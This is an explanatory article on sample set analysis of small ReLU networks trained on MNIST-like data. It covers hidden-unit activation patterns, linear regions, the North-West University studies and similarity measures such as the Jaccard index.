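# Sample set analysis of neural networks, and what single hidden units can and cannot show

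## Hidden units, sample sets and the studies that introduced them

Sample set analysis is a method for studying artificial neural networks that groups a network's inputs by which hidden units they switch on. Researchers at North-West University in South Africa developed it around 2019 and 2020 to study generalisation, the ability of a trained network to perform well on data it was not trained on. In 2022 members of the same group also tried using it to explain a network's decisions, such as why it classified a particular image as a seven. Nearly all of this work concerns small networks that sort small greyscale images into ten classes.

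### What a hidden unit computes

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixel values of an image, into an output, such as a score for each digit from zero to nine. One or more hidden layers lie between the input and the output, and each layer consists of units, which the main studies call nodes. In the simplest design, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs for a set of labelled examples, called training samples, are close to the correct ones.

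A hidden unit does two things. It multiplies each incoming value by the weight on that connection and adds up the results, in some cases together with a constant called the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

It then passes z through an activation function. These studies usually use ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Suppose a unit has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1. For the input (3, 1), z = 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, so the unit outputs 4. For the input (1, 3), z = 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, so it outputs 0. The activation function makes depth useful, because without it a stack of layers would compute only one large weighted sum.

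A unit is active, or on, for a given input when its output is above zero, and off otherwise. *DNNs as Layers of Cooperating Classifiers* (Davel, Theunissen and colleagues, 2020) makes this explicit by writing ReLU as a product, ReLU(z) = z · T(z), where T(z) is 1 if z is above zero and 0 if it is not. T is a switch, and z is the strength of the signal it lets through. Once training has fixed the weights, each input produces exactly one value of z at each unit, so each unit divides any collection of inputs into those that turn it on and those that leave it off. This division ignores strength, so an output of 0.001 counts as on just as an output of 50 does.

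Whether a sample switches a unit on also matters during training. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the error. If a unit is off for a sample, a small change in its incoming weights leaves its output at zero, so only the samples that switch the unit on affect those weights. This is why the South African researchers thought the division of samples was worth studying.

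### Sample sets and activation patterns

The sample set of a unit consists of all the inputs, usually training samples, that activate it. In *Exploring neural network training dynamics through binary node activations*, Haasbroek and Davel (2020) first define a class sample set, which contains every sample of class c for which unit i in layer l has an output above zero. The unit's full sample set is the union of its class sample sets over all classes. For example, if a unit is active only for 5,000 images of zeros and 30 images of ones, its class sample sets for zeros and ones have 5,000 and 30 members, and its full sample set has 5,030.

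An activation pattern is a string of ones and zeros that records which units of a layer are on for a given input. In a layer of five units, an input that activates only the first, third and fourth has the pattern 10110. All the inputs that share a pattern in a given layer form a pattern sample set.

An input with the pattern 10110 belongs to the sample sets of three units, so the sample sets of single units can overlap. Pattern sample sets don't overlap, because each input has only one pattern in a given layer. There are also far more possible patterns than units. Five units allow 2⁵ = 32 patterns, and a layer of 100 units, a common width in these studies, allows 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. A data set of tens of thousands of images can produce only a tiny fraction of those 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, and the number it does produce is informative.

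The names vary between papers. Mouton and Davel (2022), in *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs*, use the term "binary encodings", and Venter (2022), in *Interpreting deep neural networks with sample sets*, calls the corresponding groups "encoding sample sets". The idea of activation patterns originated outside the South African group. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025), for instance, takes its definition of them from a 2017 paper by Maithra Raghu and colleagues on what deep networks can compute.

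Entropy measures uncertainty, so it can be used to describe how much a group reveals about the class of its members. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p, the entropy in bits is the sum of −p log₂ p over all of them. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a coin that always lands heads has zero. For a sample set, the uncertain outcome is the class of an input, and the relevant quantity is the entropy that remains once we know whether the unit is on.

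### Eight inputs and two units

A small example shows why it can matter whether one looks at units singly or together. There are eight inputs, each a pair of numbers (x, y), with four in class A and four in class B. The layer has two units without a bias. Unit 1 has weight 1 on x and 0 on y, so it is on when x is positive. Unit 2 has weight 0 on x and 1 on y, so it is on when y is positive.

| Input | Class | Output of unit 1 | Output of unit 2 | Activation pattern |
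|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | A | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| (2, 1) | A | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| (−1, −2) | A | 0 | 0 | 00 |
| (−2, −1) | A | 0 | 0 | 00 |
| (1, −2) | B | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| (2, −1) | B | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| (−1, 2) | B | 0 | 2 | 01 |
| (−2, 1) | B | 0 | 1 | 01 |

The sample set of unit 1 has four members, two from each class. A randomly drawn input is equally likely to belong to either class, so its class has an entropy of one bit. Learning whether unit 1 is on or off does not reduce this entropy, because either result leaves two inputs of class A and two of class B. Unit 2 is no more informative. The size of unit 1's output does not help either, because the unit produces the values 1, 2, 0 and 0 for class A and the same values for class B.

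The two units together determine the input's class, which is A when both are on or both are off, and B when exactly one is on. So each of the four pattern sample sets contains a single class, and the entropy falls from one bit to zero.

Two members of class A activate both units and two activate neither, so no single unit is on for the whole class, even though the layer separates the classes perfectly. Venter calls a unit that is on in every pattern of a class a core node, and one that is on in only some of them a variation node.

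This shows only what is possible, because the weights and inputs are hand-picked. Training may arrange units differently, for example so that each is on for one class and off for all the others, in which case single sample sets would be enough. Only measurements on trained networks can show which arrangement occurs, or how far a real network lies between the two.

### Where the term comes from

The practice of grouping inputs by hidden activity is older than the name "sample set analysis". *Generate Inputs Sets* (Gunay, 2000), a page of a manual on analysing trained networks, describes sorting input patterns into sets according to how the network separates them at its hidden units. The user then examines each set to find the attributes that led to its members being grouped together. The manual offers two ways to form the sets, banding analysis and clustering analysis. It is not necessarily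 the first example of the practice.

The term "sample set" came out of a different question, why neural networks perform well on new data. Classical learning theory ties such performance to limited capacity, so a model flexible enough to memorise random noise should not generalise. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that neural networks can memorise noise perfectly and still generalise well. Many attempts to resolve this puzzle treated the network as a whole, but the researchers at North-West University studied its parts.

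Haasbroek and Davel credit three papers with introducing the term "sample set" at the same time. Two appeared in the proceedings of the same conference, held in Cape Town in December 2019. In *Activation gap generators in neural networks*, Davel (2019) worked out how far apart a unit's outputs for different samples must be to guarantee that a network classifies a whole set of samples correctly. In *Insights regarding overfitting on noise in deep learning*, Theunissen, Davel and Barnard (2019) studied networks trained on partly corrupted data. Theunissen, Davel and Barnard (2020) published an extended version of that work as *Benign interpolation of noise in deep learning*. They gave some training samples wrong labels, replaced others with random noise or unrelated images, and examined how MLPs with ten hidden layers of 512 units accommodated these samples.

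The third paper is *DNNs as Layers of Cooperating Classifiers* (January 2020), in which Davel and colleagues treat each unit as a small classifier trained on its own selection of the data, and each layer as a group of these classifiers working on a common task. However, *Using Summary Layers to Probe Neural Network Behaviour* (Davel, 2020) credits only the two 2019 papers with the term "sample set", likely because the third describes "a discrete set of samples at each node" without settling on the later name.

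Sample set research moved from generalisation to interpretation in February 2022. Early that month Mouton and Davel released a paper in which they convert a layer's activation patterns into a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests on whether particular units are on. Two weeks later Venter signed a master's dissertation, supervised by Davel and Theunissen, on whether sample sets could improve the explanations that existing techniques produce. Venter chose Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which scores how much each input feature counted for or against an output. Venter began with the sample sets of single units, concluded that they were not very useful for interpretation when studied individually, and so turned to pattern sample sets.

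### The four main studies

Most of the measurements on sample sets and activation patterns in trained networks come from four of these works. The networks in all four are MLPs with ReLU units. They have a bias only in the first hidden layer, which simplifies the mathematics.

| Study | Date | Networks | Data | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davel and colleagues | January 2020 | 1 to 10 hidden layers of 100 units; also 10 layers of varying width | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | What do individual hidden units contribute to classification? |
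| Haasbroek and Davel | 2020 | 1, 4 or 8 hidden layers of 20, 80 or 320 units | MNIST | How do sample sets change during training? |
| Mouton and Davel | February 2022 | 1 to 10 hidden layers of 20 or 100 units (MNIST) and 40 or 100 units (Fashion-MNIST) | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | Can activation patterns explain how each layer classifies? |
| Venter | 2022 | 10 hidden layers of 100 units; a smaller network for synthetic data | MNIST, synthetic images of curves | Can sample sets improve explanations of a network's decisions? |

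MNIST contains 70,000 images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale images of clothing, also in ten classes, and is harder to classify. The wider networks of Mouton and Davel correctly classified about 98 percent of unseen MNIST images and 88 to 89 percent of unseen Fashion-MNIST images. Venter's main network reached 98.16 percent on MNIST.

Venter also generated 80,000 images of six trigonometric curves, such as sine and cosine, to test a case where the right explanation is known in advance. Sine curves, for example, leave the bottom left and top right of the image empty, so a sound explanation should point to those regions. A network with four hidden layers, of 20, 10, 10 and 10 units, classified all the images correctly after one pass through the training data.

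The studies differ in ways that affect comparisons of their numbers. Davel and colleagues kept the version of each network that made the fewest errors on held-out validation data, and counted activation patterns on test images. Haasbroek and Davel trained for a fixed 200 passes through the data and measured sample sets on 12,000 held-out images. Their design had 54 training runs, covering nine network shapes, two error measures and three random starting points. Mouton and Davel, like Venter, trained until the network classified every training image correctly, and counted patterns mainly on those same 55,000 images. A count of groups among 55,000 images is not directly comparable with a count among 10,000. A network may also sort the images it was fitted to more neatly than new ones.

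The four studies are not independent, since Davel is an author of three and supervised the fourth. Mouton and Davel repeated some of the earlier counts on their own networks, as did Venter, which helps guard against accidents of a single training run. It is a weaker check on choices the whole group shares, such as easy images, plain MLPs and training without dropout or batch normalisation, two common additions that can change how units behave. Davel and colleagues did test some alternatives. They repeated part of their analysis with sigmoid units, whose output varies smoothly between 0 and 1, and found similar trends when they counted a unit as on if its output exceeded 0.5. Venter used only MLPs, reasoning that more complex designs would complicate a first exploration.

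### Describing a network and explaining a decision

The four studies leave open whether grouping inputs in this way explains a decision or only describes the network that made it. Venter adopts a demanding definition of interpretability from Grégoire Montavon and colleagues, in which it means how well one can determine both the rule by which a model maps inputs to outputs and how changes to the input will alter the output. A sample set is a list of inputs for which a unit was on, so it does not supply such a rule. It also does not identify the feature those inputs share or show whether the unit affected the result. A unit could be on for every image of a seven and still have outgoing weights so close to zero that removing it would not change the result.

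A sample set can accurately describe when a hidden unit is on but be wrong as an explanation of the network's answer. Venter recounts that one of the winning methods in PASCAL VOC, an annual image recognition contest that ran from 2005 to 2012, recognised horses by a copyright watermark on the horse photographs. If a network relied on the same watermark and had a hidden unit that was on for nearly all the horse photographs and almost nothing else, the unit's sample set would look like that of a horse detector, even though the network answered "horse" because of the watermark.

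## What the mathematics says about one unit and about a full activation pattern

The form of ReLU determines which inputs can change a unit's weights during training. It also determines what we can learn about the function a network computes from the on/off states of all its units together. Both results hold for any trained ReLU network, whatever the data.

### How the sample set shapes a unit's weights

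Consider the weight w on the connection from unit k to unit j in the next layer. Gradient descent changes w by −η times the rate at which the error rises with w, where η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of each step. Davel and colleagues derive that rate for a single input. A small increase in w increases unit j's weighted sum zⱼ in proportion to aₖ, the output of unit k, so

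Δw = −η · aₖ · βⱼ

where βⱼ is the rate at which the error rises with zⱼ. Since zⱼ affects the error only through unit j's output, this rate contains the ReLU switch T:

βⱼ = T(zⱼ) · (v₁β₁ + v₂β₂ + …)

Here v₁, v₂, … are the weights on unit j's outgoing connections, and β₁, β₂, … are the rates for the units those connections lead to. If an input leaves unit j off, T(zⱼ) is zero, which makes βⱼ zero, so only the inputs in a unit's sample set can change its incoming weights.

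The rates β₁ and β₂ contain switches of their own, and one can keep substituting until the output layer. The result is a sum over active paths, which are chains of connections from unit j to an output along which every hidden unit is on. For a batch, the group of samples that training processes in one step, the update is

Δw = η · Σ aₖ · (product of the weights along the path) · (target − output)

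The sum covers every input that switches on both j and k, and every active path for each of those inputs. The formula holds for mean squared error with linear outputs and for cross-entropy with softmax outputs.

Suppose aₖ is 2 for one input, and unit j has two active paths. The first has a weight product of 0.5 and ends at an output that is 0.4 too low. The second has a weight product of −1 and ends at an output that is 0.2 too high. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight changes by 0.1 × 2 × (0.5 × 0.4 + (−1) × (−0.2)) = 0.08.

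The members of a sample set do not contribute equally to a unit's training. An input that the network already fits perfectly contributes nothing, and the contribution of any other input depends on the strength of aₖ and on which later units are on. The training of one unit therefore depends on the activation patterns of later layers. The sample set also changes during training, so the inputs that activate a unit at the end are not necessarily the ones that formed its weights.

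### When an input joins or leaves the set

Haasbroek and Davel use this update to work out when an input enters or leaves a sample set. They first define a unit's node-supported cost for an input, written φ. Each active path from the unit to an output contributes the product of the weights along the path and the rate at which the error rises with that output, and φ is the sum of these contributions. It is the rate at which the error would rise with the unit's output, although Haasbroek and Davel describe it as the portion of the final cost that belongs to those paths. If φ is negative, a larger output from the unit would reduce the error. In the example above, φ is −0.4.

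Let w now stand for the whole list of a unit's incoming weights, and a(s) for the list of values that reach the unit when the input is s. The update becomes

Δw = −η · Σ φ(s) · a(s)

with the sum over the members of the batch that activate the unit. Take any input t, whether or not it is in the batch. Its weighted sum before the update is a(t)·w, where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. The update subtracts η · C(t) from it, where

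C(t) = Σ φ(s) · (a(t)·a(s))

The term a(t)·a(s) is large when t and s have high values in the same places, so C(t) is the cost of the current members, weighted by how closely each resembles t. After the update, t is in the sample set if a(t)·w is greater than η · C(t). This gives two conditions:

- An input outside the set joins if C(t) is negative and η · |C(t)| is greater than |a(t)·w|.
- An input inside the set leaves if C(t) is positive and η · C(t) is at least as large as a(t)·w.

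For example, a unit might have weights (1, −1), no bias and a learning rate of 0.1. Input A gives it the values (2, 1), so the weighted sum is 1 and the unit is on. Inputs B and C give it (1, 1.2) and (1, 3), so the sums are −0.2 and −2 and the unit is off for both. If A is the only active member of the batch and its φ is −3, the weights change by (0.6, 0.3) to (1.6, −0.7). The sum for B rises to 0.76, so B joins the set, but the sum for C rises only to −0.5, so C stays out. If φ were +3 instead, the weights would become (0.4, −1.3) and the sum for A would fall to −0.5. A would then leave the set and could not affect these weights again unless some other change switched the unit back on for it.

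In each step, only inputs within a certain margin of the boundary can change sides. This margin grows with the learning rate and with the error on the current members, so a unit can gain or lose more inputs per step while the error is large.

The conditions are exact only in the first hidden layer, where the incoming values are the raw features. In deeper layers, a(t) changes too, because the weights of earlier layers change in the same step. Haasbroek and Davel leave this change out by treating the earlier layers as frozen. The conditions also describe plain gradient descent, but both groups of experiments used Adam, a variant that uses running averages of earlier gradients. With Adam, an input can keep affecting a unit's weights for some steps after it has left the sample set.

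### Flat boundaries and linear regions

For a unit in the first hidden layer, the points where the weighted sum z equals zero form a flat boundary. This boundary is a line for two features, a plane for three, and a hyperplane for 784 pixels. The unit's sample set is the data on one side of the boundary.

In deeper layers, a unit's boundary is flat in the space of the previous layer's outputs, but in the original input space it can bend wherever it crosses the boundary of an earlier unit. The unit's sample set can therefore have bent edges or consist of several separate pieces. *Locally linear attributes of ReLU neural networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2023) plots these boundaries for small networks with two inputs, where they appear as lines.

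The geometry becomes simple again if we fix the state of every unit in every layer. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, prove that all inputs with the same full pattern form a convex polytope, a flat-sided region that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The proof goes layer by layer:

1. The state of each first-layer unit amounts to one linear inequality on the input.
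2. Once we know those states, each first-layer output is either zero or an affine function of the input, meaning a weighted sum of the features plus a constant.
3. The weighted sums in the second layer are then affine functions of the input too, so the states of the second-layer units are again linear inequalities on the input. The same holds for every later layer.
4. The region is the set of points that satisfy all the inequalities. Each inequality keeps one side of a flat boundary, and the overlap of such half-spaces is always convex.

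It follows that the whole network computes a single affine function in each of these linear regions. For a network with two hidden layers the function is

f(x) = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁x + constant

W₁, W₂ and W₃ are the weight matrices of successive layers. D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices that record the activation pattern, with a one for each unit that is on and a zero for each unit that is off. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) gives the formula for any number of layers, including the constant. Multiplying the matrices gives, for each feature and output, the exact amount by which the output changes when that feature rises by one and the input stays in the region. In a classifier, these outputs are the scores before softmax turns them into probabilities.

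### A network with two inputs and two units

Sattelberg and colleagues work through a network that solves the exclusive-or problem. Its inputs x and y are each 1 or −1, and its output should be positive if they differ and negative if they are equal. The network is

f(x, y) = 2 · ReLU(x + y + 1) − 4 · ReLU(x + y) − 1

Unit 1 is on when x + y is above −1, and unit 2 is on when x + y is above 0. This produces three regions:

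| Region | Pattern | Function in the region | Weight of x and of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y ≤ −1 | 00 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 < x + y ≤ 0 | 10 | 2x + 2y + 1 | 2 |
| x + y > 0 | 11 | −2x − 2y + 1 | −2 |

The inputs (1, −1) and (−1, 1) fall in the middle region and give an output of 1. The input (1, 1) gives −3 and (−1, −1) gives −1, so the network classifies all four correctly. The fourth pattern, 01, never occurs, because x + y cannot be above 0 and at most −1 at once. Many patterns also go unused in larger networks. Sudjianto and colleagues built a network with two inputs and layers of two and four units. It has 2⁶ = 64 conceivable patterns, but they found only 22 regions in the square they examined.

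The state of unit 1 alone determines much less than the full pattern. Unit 1 is on in both the middle and the upper region, but a higher x raises the output in the middle region and lowers it in the upper one. Knowing only that an input is in unit 1's sample set is therefore not enough to tell whether x counts for or against the positive class. In this example, unit 2 being on does determine the function, but only because the two boundaries are parallel and unit 1 is always on when unit 2 is. In a network with ten layers of 100 units, the state of one unit does not determine the states of the other 999, except by ruling out combinations that cannot occur.

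The pattern of one layer also gives less information than the full pattern. Suppose we pass f through another ReLU unit, unit 3, the only unit in a second hidden layer, and take its output as the result. Unit 3 is on when x + y lies between −0.5 and 0.5. In that band, the result rises with x where x + y < 0 and falls with x where x + y > 0, so one second-layer pattern covers two different affine functions.

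Unit 3 is off when x + y is at most −0.5 or at least 0.5. These inputs form two separate pieces. Together they are not a convex set, because they include (−1, −1) and (1, 1) but not the midpoint, (0, 0). Each first-layer pattern gives a convex region, but unit 3 can still be on in one part of that region and off in the rest, as it is in the region with pattern 11.

All inputs in a linear region have the same activation pattern in each layer, so the pattern sample set of a single layer contains the inputs from one or more regions. Grouping by one layer can produce larger groups than grouping by full pattern, but the network is no longer guaranteed to apply the same affine function to every input in a group. A single unit's sample set usually combines even more regions.

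### Methods that read off the function

Venter's definition of interpretability requires knowing the model's rule and the effect of changing an input. Unlike a sample set, the full activation pattern provides both. Several methods use this property.

Chu and colleagues' method, OpenBox, passes the training inputs through the network one at a time and records each one's full activation pattern. When a new pattern appears, it computes the affine function and the inequalities for that region. The function's weights, which they call decision features, show how each pixel counts towards a class. The weights in the inequalities show why an input falls in this region rather than a neighbouring one.

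OpenBox was tested on networks with hidden layers of 8 and 2 units that separated two kinds of Fashion-MNIST image, either ankle boots from bags or coats from pullovers. It was compared with LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. On 600 sampled test images per task, OpenBox reproduced the networks' outputs exactly, as the mathematics guarantees. LIME's simple models did not, and for coats and pullovers they were far off. In a more informative test, setting the pixels with the highest OpenBox weights to zero changed the predictions more than doing the same with LIME's weights, although the altered image may have left the region where OpenBox's weights were exact.

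*Clustering-Based Interpretation of Deep ReLU Network* (Picchiotti and Gori, 2021) describes a case in which the regions match the logic of the task. The data had ten true-or-false features, and the correct answer was "true" if v₁ and v₃ were both true, or if v₂ was true and v₃ was false. The other seven features were noise. A network with hidden layers of 4 and 2 units learned the rule perfectly, and its full activation patterns divided the inputs into three groups. One group contained every input with the answer "false". Each of the other two matched one half of the rule, and the weight of v₂ was zero in the group where only v₁ and v₃ mattered.

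Picchiotti and Gori also applied the method to passenger data from the *Titanic*, where a network of the same size predicted survival with 77 percent accuracy. It again formed three groups: a large mixed one, one of third-class men whom it always predicted to die, and one of first-class women whom it always predicted to survive. Greater age raised the predicted chance of survival among the first-class women and lowered it in the other two groups. A single ranking of features for the whole network would have hidden this difference. However, Picchiotti and Gori caution that the weights are hard to interpret as importance if the features are strongly correlated or very numerous. Images have both problems, because they contain many pixels and neighbouring ones are strongly correlated.

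In *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026) use a method called Re3 to compute the affine function separately for each input they want to explain. They also calculate how far an input can change before the explanation no longer holds. For each hidden unit, they divide the absolute value of its weighted sum by the length of its weight vector, and take the smallest result over all units as the distance to the edge of the region.

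On the Iris data, which has four measurements per flower, rescaled to a common spread, the median distance was 0.145 in a network with two hidden layers and 0.109 in one with three. In the three-layer network, a tenth of the test flowers had a distance of 0.012 or less. These figures are only approximate limits on how far one can change a flower's measurements, because the formula as written measures distance in the input features for first-layer units but in the preceding layer's outputs for deeper units. They still suggest that many of the changes posed in "what if" questions would move a flower out of its region, and the weights would then no longer apply.

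### Regions that hold a single input

The main objection to these methods is that a network can have so many regions that most inputs are nearly alone in theirs. The number of occupied regions varies enormously between networks:

| Study | Data | Hidden layers | Training inputs | Occupied regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picchiotti and Gori | True-or-false features | 4, 2 | 100,000 | 3 |
| Chu and colleagues | Coats and pullovers | 8, 2 | 8,000 | 23 |
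| Sudjianto and colleagues | Home loans | 5, 5 | 6,568 | 62 |
| Barua and colleagues | Spam emails | 16, 8, 4 | about 3,680 | 1,981 |
| Sudjianto and colleagues | FICO credit data | 40, 40, 40, 40 | about 7,900 | 7,423 |

In the FICO network, 98.2 percent of the regions contained a single case or cases of only one class. For plain networks on MNIST, Barua and colleagues counted between 9,921 and 9,996 regions, nearly one per image. Sattelberg and colleagues note that fewer than 1 percent of MNIST training images share a region, even in simple networks. New inputs also fall outside the regions that the training data occupied. In the spam network, test emails occupied 507 regions, 235 of which contained no training email.

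When a region contains only one image, the affine function is still exact, but it no longer describes a group. Its weights are the gradient of the output at that image, which one can compute without grouping any images. Sudjianto and colleagues say that functions supported by so few cases are unreliable, and they treat these regions as a sign that the network has more units than it needs.

They respond by merging neighbouring regions with similar weights, attaching very small groups to the nearest large one, and fitting a new linear model to the data in each merged region. In the home-loan network, this reduced 62 regions to 3 and raised the test AUC from 0.832 to 0.839. Here, AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen default above a randomly chosen non-default.

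On the FICO data, the merged models had an average AUC of 0.805 over 100 repetitions, against 0.800 for the original networks. This difference is smaller than the variation between repetitions. Merging often left a single linear model, which suggests that a deep network was unnecessary for the task. Merging worsened performance where the true boundary was curved. On two concentric rings of points, the AUC fell from 0.917 to 0.872.

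Merging also makes the explanation inexact, because the new linear models are fitted to the data and their weights describe a replacement for the network. The original network still determines which linear model applies to an input, unless one also uses what Sudjianto and colleagues call flattening. Flattening builds a new network with a single hidden layer, containing one unit for each merged model, and trains it further. On the home loan data, this network reached a test AUC of 0.837.

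Sattelberg and colleagues clustered the affine functions and left the regions unchanged. They collected the functions for the 60,000 MNIST training images, grouped similar ones separately for each digit, and replaced each test image's functions with the nearest cluster averages. In a network with one hidden layer of 128 units, accuracy fell from 96.0 to 92.3 percent with ten clusters per digit, which means that many of its regions have nearly the same function. The regions of ResNet-152, a much deeper network, were less alike. Its accuracy fell from 98.9 to 81.7 percent with ten clusters and reached only 93.8 percent with 10,000. The clusters do not replace the original network, because finding the nearest averages for an image requires the image's own functions from that network.

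Training can also make a network form fewer regions. Picchiotti and Gori obtained their three groups with a penalty on unit activity. Without the penalty, a network solved the same task with eight groups, one for each combination of the three relevant features. Chu and colleagues required weights to be non-negative and encouraged most of them to be zero. On images of coats and pullovers, one region then held more than 98 percent of the training images, and test accuracy was 86.7 percent, compared with 86.8 percent without these constraints.

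Standard penalties are less dependable. Barua and colleagues found that penalising activity and large weights reduced the number of regions in some networks and increased it in others. They propose penalising the variety of activation patterns directly, but leave this to future work. They also placed convolutional layers, which detect local image features, before the network they analysed. This cut the number of regions for MNIST to between 3,227 and 6,623, but the exact weights then apply to 128 learned features whose meaning is unexplained.

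## What the sample sets of single units look like in trained networks

The full activation pattern of a network can divide a data set so finely that most inputs are alone in their region. A single unit divides the data much more coarsely, and in the deeper layers of the networks studied so far, its sample set often contains every member of a class.

### Nearly all of a class or nearly none

Davel and colleagues trained an MNIST network with ten hidden layers of 100 units and computed the percentage of each digit's images that turn each unit on. Most units in the first two hidden layers are on for some images of several digits and do not favour any one digit. The pattern changes abruptly in deeper layers, where a unit is on for virtually all the images of a digit or for none of them.

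The rule applies to each class separately, so a deep unit need not detect just one digit. It could be on for every image of a three, five or eight and off for images of the other seven digits. Early units vary much more. Some are on for a large part of the data and others for only one or two images.

The all-or-none pattern appeared in networks of many shapes, provided they had enough layers and units. Davel and colleagues found that it was generally weaker with batch normalisation, with noise in the training data, or with an optimiser that does not adapt its step sizes. Venter trained a network of the same shape with such an optimiser, plain stochastic gradient descent, and still found that deep units were on for nearly all or nearly none of a class. The pattern held for the training images and for two sets of images not used to fit the weights, so it is not just due to memorising the training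 data. It also recurred in networks trained from other random starting points.

Venter also counted how many units in each layer respond to each digit. This number rises from the first hidden layer to the second, then falls steadily towards the output. Venter does not explain the initial rise. In a deep layer, then, relatively few units respond to a given digit, and most of those are on for nearly all of its images.

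### How the sets grow and shrink during training

Haasbroek and Davel tracked the sets during training by measuring each unit's activation fraction, the share of a class's images that turn it on, averaged over the ten classes. For most units this fraction rises very early and then falls gradually until the end of training. At the peak, most units are on for most images. With cross-entropy as the error measure, the sets shrink faster in shallow layers than in deep ones. With mean squared error, the sets in the first hidden layer shrink faster than the rest.

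Some units and networks did not follow this pattern. A few units were on for almost no images at any stage, so they contributed very little to the network. In networks with eight hidden layers trained on mean squared error, the sets in the deeper layers grew to contain almost all the images and then shrank. In networks with a single hidden layer of 320 units trained on the same error measure, the average set shrank from the start.

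The sets begin to shrink at about the time the error begins to fall. Haasbroek and Davel conjecture that the large initial error adds inputs to each set, and that units become more selective as soon as the error starts to fall. Their update conditions explain why many inputs can enter or leave a set while the error is large, but not why more should enter than leave at first.

They also measured how well an image's class predicts whether a unit is on. Their score, predictability, is one minus the entropy, in bits, of the unit's state given the class. A unit that is on for every image in some classes and for none in the others scores 1, and a unit that is on for half the images in every class scores 0. The average score rose in every layer at the start of training, then kept rising in most layers but levelled off or fell in a few of the shallower ones. It was consistently higher in deeper layers.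 This agrees with the all-or-none pattern Davel and colleagues found.

Haasbroek and Davel take the rising scores to mean that units become more sensitive to class. But a unit that is on for 99 percent of every class scores 0.92 without distinguishing the classes at all. A highly predictable state is therefore evidence of class sensitivity only if the unit is also off for a substantial part of the data. In the reverse direction, a unit's state remained a poor predictor of the class throughout training.

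### Venter's comparison of sets

Venter wanted to know whether the sets of single units could group a network's explanations in a useful way, and began by comparing their members. The measure was the Jaccard index, which divides the number of members that two sets share by the number of members in either set:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If one unit is on for 80 images and another is on for 70, and 50 images are in both sets, the two sets together contain 100 different images and the index is 50/100, or 0.5. The index ranges from 0 for sets with no images in common to 1 for identical sets.

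Venter computed the index for pairs of units, both within each layer and across the whole network, using the images of one digit at a time. The index was high almost only when both sets were large, and these large sets contained nearly all the images of the digit. Similarity increased gradually with set size in the early layers but jumped from very little to nearly complete in the deeper ones. The group of nearly identical sets also grew with each deeper layer.

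Venter gives three reasons why single sets showed little promise for improving explanations:

- Deep in the network, a unit's set for a class tends to be either very large or very small.
- The large sets become larger with depth.
- The number of nearly identical sets that contain almost the whole class also increases with depth.

Venter concluded from the sizes and overlaps of these sets that they are "not that useful with regard to interpretability when studied individually". Venter did not make relevance maps for the inputs in a single unit's set, which would have been a more direct test.

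### How set size affects the Jaccard index

Two large sets drawn from the same class must overlap, whatever the units compute. Suppose two units are each on for 95 percent of a class. Even if they are off for completely different images, both are on for 90 percent of the class. Every image is then in at least one of the sets, so the index is 0.90, the lowest value it can take. In general, if the units are on for shares p and q of the class and p + q is at least 1, the index cannot be lower than p + q − 1.

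Ecologists have the same problem when they compare the places where two species live. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, prove that two independent sets have an expected index of

pq / (p + q − pq)

For two units that are each on for 95 percent of a class, the formula gives 0.905. The table lists its values for several pairs, along with the limits that follow from set size alone.

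| Share of the class in set 1 | Share in set 2 | Lowest possible index | Expected if unrelated | Highest possible index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 0.980 | 0.980 | 1 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.900 | 0.905 | 1 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.333 | 1 |
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.053 | 1 |
| 95% | 10% | 0.050 | 0.099 | 0.105 |

A large set and a small one always have a low index, and two very large sets always have a high one. Most of what Venter observed would therefore appear even if each unit's set had random members, as long as the set sizes stayed the same. Venter acknowledges several times that set size could explain the results.

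When Venter sorted the units of a layer by set size, adjacent units in this order always showed some similarity, especially in deep layers. This is harder to explain by set size, which does not force two small sets to overlap. Clear similarity between small sets would mean that the units respond to the same unusual images. Venter does not report how strong the similarity was for small sets or compare it with the value expected by chance.

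One way to correct for size, used by Chung and colleagues, is to subtract the expected value from the observed one, so that unrelated sets score about zero. But the highest possible score still depends on size. It is 0.095 for two sets that each contain 95 percent of a class and 0.667 for two that each contain half of it.

Mainali, Slud and colleagues (2022), in *A better index for analysis of co-occurrence and similarity*, propose a measure called α that avoids this problem. Applied to units, it compares the probability p₁ that unit B is on when unit A is on with the probability p₂ that B is on when A is off:

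α = log[(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) / (p₂ / (1 − p₂))]

Two units could each be on for 1,900 of the 2,000 images in a class. If both are on for the same 1,805 images, p₁ and p₂ are both 0.95, so the units are unrelated and α is 0, although the Jaccard index is 0.905. If both are on for the same 1,880 images, p₁ is about 0.99 and p₂ is 0.20. The Jaccard index rises only to 0.979, but α rises to about 5.9 because the units are now mostly off for the same images.

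The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Mainali and colleagues reanalysed a study of plant life on 16 Italian islands in two periods. The original study, which used the Jaccard index, contradicted the theory that large, well-connected islands have more stable communities. With α, the same data supported it.

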